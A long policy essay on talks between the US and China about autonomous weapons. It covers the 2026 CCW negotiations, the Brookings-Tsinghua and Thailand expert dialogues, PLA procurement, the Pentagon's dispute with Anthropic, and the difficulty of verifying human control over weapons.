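The agreed description of an autonomous weapon is much closer to the Pentagon's than to China's 2018 description. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The weapon does not have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. When the final session opened, the chair told the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations still wanted to add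 a reference to lethality. Lethality is also the first of China's criteria, though the chair did not name the delegations.

In den Bosch also explained how he understood the description, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript of the session. He said that people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they pick out a particular formation, but that the weapon is autonomous if they give it a class of targets and it selects which ones to attack. By that test, the radar-hunting munition is an autonomous weapon. If China accepts the chair's reading, it has moved a long way from its 2018 definition, under which the munition was not autonomous.

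The group described the human role as "control and human judgment", which combines the two countries' preferred terms. The 2025 draft gives examples, such as limiting the types of target, the length and area of an attack and the number of strikes, and making sure that people can deactivate the weapon or that it can disable itself. These are roughly the precautions the radar hunter's crew would take. The final wording differs from the draft in places, so some of these examples may have been changed or dropped.

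Delegations reached some of the agreement by leaving out disputed text. Under the 2025 draft, states were not to manufacture or stockpile weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing in the last week because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

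Even so, the September text is a better basis for US-China talks than anything from Shenzhen. Both governments publicly welcomed it in separate statements at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate singled out the description of the weapons and the paragraphs on control and human judgment as advances. China's much shorter statement welcomed the report and supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW.

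### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. A campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Under the consensus rule, any member could block the negotiations.

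Early on 21 November the conference agreed that experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years. That is fair, although the experts now have a text to work from.

Russia did most of the blocking. It argued that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient and raised procedural objections from the first day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Diplomats at the talks told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a compromise.

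China was on the other side, at least formally. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, lists it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This fits China's earlier papers, but "willingness" could mean very little. Since Russia was certain to object, China could back a protocol without much risk of having to negotiate one. Its attitude will be easier to judge when the experts discuss a text that would restrict weapons the PLA wants.

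The Geneva conference took place in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. American delegates cited the discussion between Trump and Xi about human control over autonomous weapons but remained reluctant to accept a treaty. Their reference to the discussion supports Bessent's claim that the presidents talked about weapons, though it also comes from the American side.

In den Bosch had warned in March that without agreement some countries might seek a breakaway treaty, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and neither China nor the United States joined either treaty. Both would probably stay out of a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons too. The two-year mandate makes such a treaty less likely for now.

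### Work for lawyers

The most useful joint project would be to compare how the two militaries review weapons. The 2025 draft encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security. In September the American delegate proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply international humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, arguing that these would build confidence and transparency. China had already spoken, so its silence on the proposal that day reveals little about its position.

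Lawyers from both sides could start with an invented weapon, so that neither would have to reveal a real one. They might take the radar hunter and answer the same questions separately:

1. Does any treaty ban it outright?
2. Can its users limit its effects to military objects?
3. What tests would show how often it mistakes a civilian radar for a military one?
4. What limits on time, area and targets should go with approval?
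5. Who can refuse approval, and at what stage of development?

They could then change the facts. Suppose that in tests the munition attacks one civilian harbour radar in 200, and that after a software update it finds twice as many military radars but attacks one harbour radar in 50. The lawyers would have to decide whether the update needs a fresh review. The American delegate said the group had run out of time on reviews of modified weapons, and France raised the subject too. Each side would also learn something about the other's testing from the answers.

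Agreeing on terms is a smaller task but still worthwhile. In den Bosch thought words like "substantially" were ambiguous and replaced them with "material", but lawyers could easily disagree about whether going from one error in 200 to one in 50 is material. Officials would also need Chinese and English versions of "control" and "judgment" that mean the same thing. They could start from the unofficial glossaries that experts from the two countries have already drafted.

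Regular exchanges between military lawyers would be harder to arrange, because Xi or the Central Military Commission would have to let PLA lawyers attend. The lawyers could meet in Geneva if both delegations brought them to the expert sessions of 2027 and 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, could be a suitable host. In September 2024 China joined the ICRC and five other countries in starting a global initiative to strengthen commitment to IHL, so it would find it hard to argue that IHL is an American subject.

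Meeting in Geneva would also partly protect the work from quarrels between the two countries. China stayed in the CCW when it shut down most of its military channels with the United States in August 2022, and it took part in the next expert session, in March 2023, while those channels were still closed. Walking out of a meeting with more than a hundred other states would do little to punish Washington, and China would lose its say in the rules. Both countries attended the review conference in November 2026 despite their dispute over chips that week.

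### Agreement in principle, disagreement in use

The main objection is that governments can agree on a principle because each expects to apply it differently. Just before the report was adopted in September, for example, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control of a weapon. Russia's delegate said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Neither China nor the United States would necessarily disagree, and either could say that a person who launches a drone swarm has exercised "control and human judgment."

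The precedent from cyber operations is discouraging. In 2013 a UN group of experts that included China and the United States agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. Another group failed to reach agreement in 2017, largely over how self-defence and IHL should apply. According to many accounts, China was among the states that objected, arguing that discussing the laws of war would make cyber war seem legitimate. In 2021, though, a further group that included both countries agreed that IHL applies to cyber operations in armed conflicts. The agreed wording had become clearer over those eight years, but there was no obvious change in how either country conducted cyber operations.

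IHL also leaves out much of what worries people about the US-China relationship. It applies only in armed conflict, so it has little bearing on a drone boat that hits a patrol ship in peacetime because of a software fault. Even in a war, lawyers who agreed about the radar hunter could disagree about which rules governed its use over Taipei, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and might call a war there an internal conflict, to which Additional Protocol I does not apply. The basic duty to spare civilians would still hold under customary law, and fighting between American and Chinese forces would still be an international conflict.

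These are good reasons to expect little from another statement of principle. They are weaker objections to working through cases, since that is how lawyers would find out where they disagree. If Chinese lawyers would approve a four-hour search over a city, for example, it is better for the Pentagon to learn that in a seminar than in a war.

Another objection is that both governments use law against each other. Since 2003 the PLA has officially treated "legal warfare" as a form of struggle, alongside psychological warfare and the shaping of public opinion. The United States cites a 2016 arbitration ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea, although it has never ratified the treaty the ruling is based on. An American lawyer who admitted in a seminar that a targeting system makes mistakes might find the remark quoted in a Chinese newspaper, probably alongside coverage of the strike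 on the Iranian girls' school. A PLA lawyer would have the same worry about the American press, and would face worse consequences at home.

Confidential meetings and hypothetical cases would reduce that risk but not remove it. Accusations can also do some good, because a government that condemns a rival for breaking a rule will find it harder to break that rule itself. If China criticises an American drone strike for lacking human control, other countries will ask what control the PLA requires.

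The two countries have accepted a legal ban on a new weapon before. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was marketing such a laser that year, and the Pentagon had been developing one that could have blinded soldiers, but cancelled it. China joined the ban in 1998 and the United States in 2009. China's first paper on autonomous weapons, in 2016, cited this ban as a model. But neither military wanted blinding lasers nearly as much as both now want autonomous drones, so their lawyers will probably find it easier to agree on conditions for using such drones than on a list of drones to ban.

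## Unofficial talks between experts

American and Chinese experts have been comparing definitions and arguing over hypothetical accidents since 2019, well before their governments agreed to talk about AI. In these Track 2 dialogues, participants can try out ideas without committing their governments, which can ignore any they dislike. The talks may also help prepare for official ones. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former official says somebody has to "set the table" before officials feel comfortable recommending such a complicated subject to their leaders.

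### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held the first round of their dialogue in Beijing in October 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese team, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American team.

The teams kept their findings confidential until December 2020. Fu and Allen (2020) then reported in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the teams had discussed which targets and training data should be off limits, how humans should oversee AI weapons, and how to build international norms. The teams agreed that such weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated. Fu also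 wrote that a total ban would be hard to agree on and that the militarisation of AI was "all but inevitable". Chinese diplomats were still supporting a narrow ban at the UN.

The dialogue held its fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, with more than 40 people attending, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao Qian, who has taken part from the start, said new sanctions made the meetings harder. Even so, the dialogue has probably lasted partly because cancelling a seminar would put little pressure on either government.

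Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, now leads the American team. Other American participants have included a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force and an Anthropic executive. The Chinese list in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) includes two retired PLA senior colonels and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". It also includes Wu Riqiang, Qi Haotian and Sun Chenghao, which means that much of what foreigners read about Chinese caution on military AI comes from a fairly small group.

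A round usually lasts two days. In Munich in February 2025, the experts spent one session on more than 20 terms about AI risk, another on ranking risks, and a third on a simulation of AI in military command, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considered these memos among its most useful products. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, he explained that if each country thinks the other doesn't understand the flaws in AI, each has a reason to neglect safety and rush its own systems into service.

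Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. The first were simple hypotheticals, such as an accidental attack by an AI-enabled weapon. She never said which country was responsible, so that participants would think about a danger they shared instead of defending their own side. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team to work out how an AI mistake could escalate a conventional war. Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* mentions other scenarios about autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and about large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

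Recent rounds have spent more time on other dangers. The Munich meeting of February 2026 covered AI systems that escape control, misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security.

### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they used the same words differently. By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two teams had reached what CISS calls a "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao and Zhu describe this as a consensus. But in August 2024 the teams published separate glossaries. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they preferred to compare each side's definitions rather than settle for the minimum both could accept.

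Jeong and Yeo's *Preventing Blind Trust* correctly objects that there is still no agreed glossary, but wrongly claims that the Americans left out "meaningful human control". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines the term, quite differently from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Both teams later defined "loss of control" too, and the Chinese definition is in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

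| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | People make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have the training and a tested weapon that let them control it | A person confirms at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before the strike |
| Autonomous weapon | The Pentagon's: it selects and engages targets without further human input | No single definition; repeats China's 2022 split between acceptable and unacceptable weapons |
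| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not operate as humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The two definitions of human control give opposite results in some cases. A radar-hunting munition with no radio link fails the Chinese definition because nobody confirms the target before the strike, but it could meet the American one if its crew knew enough when they launched it. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving each target on a machine-generated list meets the Chinese requirement to confirm every target, but probably doesn't know enough to meet the American definition.

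Neither definition is binding on either country's military. According to the Chinese glossary, "meaningful human control" is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. The American definition comes from a paper that Michael Horowitz co-wrote before he joined the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's own policy is worded differently.

The different definitions of "loss of control" could matter for the new incident channel. Suppose a drone boat rams a ship because its software misread the ship's course, although an operator could have stopped the boat. The Chinese definition would count this as a loss of control because the boat did not do what its owners intended. The American definition would not, because a human could still direct the boat. If the two governments used the phrase to decide what to report, a Chinese officer might expect a notice that an American officer saw no need to send.

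### Sisson's scheme for choosing what to govern first

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a way for the two countries to decide which military uses of AI to govern first. Her scheme opens *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the 2025 collection in which Xiao made her argument about the security dilemma. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. **Initiation:** a system fails, or a government uses it dangerously. The failure may be an error that engineers can identify, an error they cannot, or a signal distorted by natural causes. The government may disrupt or destroy something, either on purpose or through an accident or unauthorised act.
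2. **Action:** other states see what the system does, but not necessarily why.
3. **Effect:** the action harms civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment.
4. **Response:** the harmed state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates. If it uses AI to do so, those systems may also fail and make the crisis worse.

Governments can try to prevent such crises or prepare to limit the harm. Either way, they have to choose where to start, and Sisson offers three ways to rank priorities. The first is risk, the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness. The second is volume, the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis. The third is time, how soon the technology will be ready for use. Governments can also combine these methods, or put the worst dangers to civilians first.

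The choice of method could decide the whole agenda, as these invented figures show:

| Use of AI | Yearly chance of a crisis | Seriousness | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol drone boats | 10% | 10 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Self-spreading cyber weapon | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 20 | 1 |
| Missile warning | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Missile warning ranks first by risk, the cyber weapon by volume, and drone boats by time. If the chance of a missile-warning crisis were 0.05 percent instead of 0.5 percent, its risk score would fall to 0.5 and it would rank last. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities. The other methods also have weaknesses, because people cannot foresee every scenario and often misjudge how fast a technology will develop.

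Kahl added a list of practical steps in the same collection. The two countries could:

- agree on categories of AI failures and incidents;
- exchange their principles for testing military AI, but not the code;
- notify each other of exercises with drone swarms;
- adopt checks to stop anyone from faking messages on official channels;
- require a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between their forces;
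- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

The rule for peacetime encounters would cover a drone boat firing on a patrol ship, which a pledge limited to "major" military operations would not. The PLA might dislike the rule because it would also make American patrols safer.

Sun and Xiao were replying to Sisson, not Kahl, but parts of their answers are relevant to Kahl's list. Sun thinks probability cannot be calculated for now and would start with technologies close to deployment, while watching for others that might suddenly catch up. He suggests that countries give advance notice of deployments, report after operations and hold joint crisis simulations. Advance notice of deployments would go further than the notice of exercises on Kahl's list, and it is hard to imagine the PLA agreeing to it. Sun also wants people to be able to show that human control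 is real, because operators often end up giving only formal approval.

Both Chinese scholars doubt that technical measures can do much without better political relations. Xiao welcomes Sisson's ranking as an academic starting point but calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Kahl wants steps that the two countries could take despite their rivalry, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. The history of the 1972 naval agreement supports Kahl, at least where both militaries want the same protection. Sisson described her scheme more modestly, as groundwork for a time when politics might be less rigid.

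### The dialogue in Thailand

A separate group of American, Chinese and other experts met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official AI talks in Geneva. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The group had already worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. By 2024 it was finishing standards for testing military AI.

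The organisers tried to show that general principles would not help in an accident. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" hits the other country's plane and kills the pilot. The country responsible blames the algorithm, but it cannot prove this unless it has already done a lot of work on testing and transparency. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to discuss principles and saw that they would have to get into detail.

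The experts then worked on what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other lead an investigation into its military, so the group looked for standards that would let each country trust the other's inquiry. The country responsible would have to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

These discussions could be tense. When the group debated acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 percent. The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 percent risk of an accident, and he asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

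The claim that the method moved the Chinese side beyond principles comes from the same official, who helped run the exercises and had reason to think well of them. DefenseScoop quotes no Chinese participant. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which came out of nearly two years of talks among American, Chinese and other experts, offers some indirect support. It is probably the document the group was finishing in Thailand, since the subject and timing match. If so, some Chinese experts spent a long time on the details of testing, though that doesn't show that the PLA changed its testing or its attitude to talks.

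### What reached the two governments

Participants in both dialogues think the talks influenced official policy. The former official told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been listed among the results of the Woodside summit in November 2023. That is possible, but the American AI commission had proposed official talks in 2021, and by late 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a concern for most governments.

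The nuclear pledge is the most promising case in which expert talks may have influenced the two governments. Brookings announced in April 2024 that its experts and Tsinghua's agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same principle in Lima. Kahl later said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts had agreed on, but he did not say the experts had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further, saying progress on the pledge "came from the publication of a common glossary".

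Forrest's version is hard to believe. By Sullivan's account, officials had already been working on the pledge for at least nine months when the glossaries appeared in August 2024. The United States had also made a broader pledge with Britain and France in 2022, so American officials did not need the experts to suggest the idea. The experts may have helped more in Beijing, by assuring Chinese officials that they would give up little by making the pledge, but no official from either country is known to have said that they did.

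There is better evidence that these experts are in contact with their governments than that they influence policy. The Americans in the Thailand group met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to brief them afterwards. CISS does research for China's foreign ministry, according to the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, and Fu is a former vice foreign minister. In the same collection, Qi writes that Track 2 talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

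The official talks have also shaped the experts' discussions. A month after the Geneva meeting, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent a whole session on the official dialogue and called for more technical exchanges, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Dubai in November 2025, they used the Lima pledge as a basis for discussing AI and nuclear weapons, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts may be most useful in working on the pledge, since the governments are not known to have followed up on it themselves.

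### Whom the Chinese participants speak for

Critics object that Chinese experts cannot speak for the PLA. Schneider agrees, and says that nobody in the dialogue can speak directly for either military. She also sees an imbalance, because the Pentagon has published its policies on military AI and the Americans are still waiting for comparable Chinese statements. Chinese experts may therefore have little published policy to explain.

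Some of the Chinese participants, however, are close to the PLA. The group that wrote the 2024 Chinese glossary included two serving academics from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. They could probably pass on ideas that a civilian professor could not, but nothing suggests that they had authority to agree to anything.

Defenders of Track 2 talks usually say that the talks are meant to explore ideas, and that participants who could bind their governments would have to be more careful about what they said. That is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes an expert's agreement for Chinese policy. The American AI commission came close to this mistake in 2021, when it took Chinese attendance at Track 2 talks as a hopeful sign at about the time the PLA was refusing to put AI on the agenda.

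Some critics also worry that Chinese participants collect intelligence. The former official assumes that somebody at every meeting has that job, and doesn't mind: "We actually want to impart information." A report through Chinese intelligence might even reach Beijing faster. This is a good argument when the Americans want China to know something, such as why an untested weapon is dangerous, but a weaker one when they reveal things unintentionally. Simulated crises use invented countries and weapons, which protects secret details, but Chinese participants can still watch how a former Pentagon policy chief reacts.

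## Military practice, verification and the case against talking

The experts in the Track 2 talks have little published Chinese policy to discuss, but the PLA's procurement notices are surprisingly detailed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The PLA published them between January 2023 and December 2024, apparently hoping to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry.

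### What the PLA has been trying to buy

The three researchers, who work at CSET, used keywords and a language model to find the notices and then read a large share of them. They concentrated on sensing, communications, targeting and command, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports. Their study is therefore mainly about software that would tell weapons where to go. Among other things, the PLA asked for:

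- software that combines data from satellites, radar and drones to find and track ships;
- sonar analysis to detect submarines and help torpedoes home in on them;
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 320 kilometres;
- forecasting tools that use news and social media to predict unrest and political tension;
- a library of material for making fake videos, drawn from sources in at least ten languages.

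Some of these requests fit badly with Chinese diplomacy. Beijing says it opposes an arms race in space, but the PLA also wanted algorithms for tracking satellites and possibly targeting them, though Probasco and colleagues caution that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object to detect. The conflict with China's statements on human control is less direct, since none of the requests they describe is for a weapon that attacks without permission. But one person cannot steer 80 aircraft, so such a system would have to leave most of the flying, and perhaps other tasks, to software.

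The decision aids may be a bigger worry than the drones. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay based on CSET's research and reposted by QOSHE, argues that Chinese leaders distrust their inexperienced officers and may be tempted to use software to make up for them. An officer who has been told that the software is more reliable than he is will be unlikely to overrule it, even if the rules require his approval. Tools that analyze social media are also easy to manipulate. If someone flooded the internet with false reports of American troop movements during a crisis, a Chinese forecasting tool might count them as warning signs.

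Procurement notices have serious limits as evidence. This set excludes classified projects and contains no requests for major weapons. Many of the notices had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. A request does not show that anyone built the product, that it worked or that a unit adopted it. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers withhold the references because the material is sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

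Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because they show that the PLA has chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. McFaul said in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that the range of technologies showed how little the United States can do to constrain China's military modernisation. With so many suppliers, sanctions on a few companies would probably not stop the work.

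### Weapons that China exports

Chinese manufacturers have been more open with customers about autonomous weapons than the PLA has been with the Pentagon. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including when carrying out lethal strikes. One of them, Ziyan, has marketed its Blowfish, a small armed helicopter, as able to make precision strikes autonomously. Defense One reported at the time that Ziyan was negotiating with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

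These sales look inconsistent with the ban that China backed at the UN, but that ban would not cover a Blowfish with a recall button. Advertisements are also poor evidence of performance because arms companies exaggerate, and no Blowfish is publicly known to have chosen and attacked its own target in combat. The advertisements do show that Chinese companies expected they could sell autonomous weapons abroad without trouble from their government.

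### AI in the American campaigns of 2026

The United States has used AI in war on a scale that China has not. In their CNAS essay, Stokes and Remler treat the campaigns against Venezuela and Iran as proof of an American advantage over a Chinese military whose AI remains untested. There is little public evidence on Venezuela. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, a summary of a Washington Post report, reports that American forces used Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, during the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, but does not explain what it contributed.

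Much more is known about the US campaign in Iran. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. The Washington Post reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude, in an article The News reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them.

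"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying. He said AI had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though officers could have spent longer on each because many teams work at once and planners had presumably prepared some targets before the war. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers took, so outsiders can't judge how meaningful their approval was.

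The strike on the girls' school in Minab came on the first day and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target, but if outdated data was the cause, the people who approved the target did not catch the mistake.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The clearest public argument about American policy on autonomous weapons has been between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, refused on 26 February to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and objected only that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He also said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's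 offer to work together on reliability.

The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He presumably meant weapons with no human involvement, since the Pentagon has spent years developing weapons with a good deal of autonomy. The dispute was therefore over a limit on something the Pentagon said it did not plan to do. Officials could still reasonably object to a company setting military policy through a contract, and Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the government.

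On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude reportedly helped plan the strikes.

The courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim" and ruled against the government. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the restrictions built into Claude, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military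 operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

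None of these rulings decides whether American forces may use autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 still allows after review. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) objects that courts and companies are settling American policy on military AI, and argues that Washington cannot negotiate credibly until it fixes this. That goes too far, because the directive states policy more clearly than anything China has published. But American diplomats would struggle to explain to their Chinese counterparts why the Pentagon blacklisted a supplier over a use it says it doesn't want.

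### The drone programmes and the new command

The Pentagon has been trying to buy drones in large numbers since at least August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme. She wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. News reports suggest that the programme had delivered hundreds by its deadline.

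Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to unite the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained the memo of 30 November, which calls for a nominee to lead the command by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October that year. Congress must approve a new command of this kind. If it does not act, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has. The mission statement that Vincent quotes focuses on building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. It does not mention human control, although the directive would still apply to the command's weapons.

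### Why a promise about software is hard to check

Suppose a drone has a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead. In one mode, it finds something that looks like a missile launcher, sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval. In the other, it attacks as soon as its software assigns the target a confidence score of 90 percent. The drone looks the same from outside in both modes, and the difference could be a single setting. An inspector who watched it wait for approval would not know whether it would still do so after a software update.

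Reading the software would not prove compliance either. Inspectors would need to know that the version they read was the one running on thousands of drones, and that nobody would replace it when a war started. Much of the software's behaviour comes from training on data, so there may be no line of code that shows when it will mistake a bus for a launcher. The inspection would also reveal which launchers the drone recognises, at what range, and what confuses it, and an enemy could use that information to build decoys. Neither military would agree to such an inspection, and refusing would not be evidence of cheating.

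Watching from a distance has similar problems. Radio traffic between a drone and its base shows that they are connected, but not that a person is making the decisions. If a drone keeps attacking after jamming has cut its link, it is probably choosing targets itself, though it may be flying to coordinates an operator entered earlier. Wreckage can also help. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart captured Russian V2U drones and found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia chip. The hardware showed that the drone could process images on board, but not what orders its crew had given it.

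### What the militaries could show each other

The two militaries could still exchange some useful things without opening up a weapon.

| What they share | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and rules | What officers are supposed to do | Whether they do it in a war |
| Test standards | How much testing a weapon should get before service | Whether it got that much |
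| Test results | Roughly how often it failed in those tests | Whether the tests resembled combat |
| A demonstration | That a mode with human approval exists | Whether there is another mode |
| Incident records | What happened in one accident | Whether the record is complete and genuine |

Even a perfect score in hundreds of tests is limited evidence that a weapon is reliable. A drone that picks the wrong target one time in a hundred still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent tests without an error (0.99^300). A perfect score is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is far below. At the pace of the first day in Iran, a 1 percent error rate would mean ten wrong targets a day. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a military would need about 30,000 tests without an error, and the other side would have to believe the tests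 were realistic.

Incident records are the most promising, because militaries can make them harder to fake. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed that militaries keep sealed records of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. A computer would turn each record into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters any detail. The military would hand over the hash soon after the attack and keep the record secret. If another country later complained, the military could release the record, and anyone could recompute the hash to see whether it matched.

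This would catch a military that rewrote its records after an accident, but not one that invented the record before making the hash or failed to record an attack at all. It also could not show whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed a button. But forging a record within minutes, before knowing what the other side's sensors picked up, is much harder than inventing a story a month later. The incident channel could use hashes for peacetime accidents without either side having to reveal how its weapons work.

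### The case against talking

The most serious objection to negotiating with China about autonomous weapons is that an agreement nobody can verify will restrain only the side that obeys it. Courts, congressional committees and a hostile press scrutinize American officials, and the Anthropic lawsuit shows how much of a secret dispute can become public. If the Pentagon broke a promise on human control, somebody would probably leak it. PLA officers face no comparable scrutiny. American commanders might therefore give up drones that can fight through jamming while Chinese commanders secretly kept theirs.

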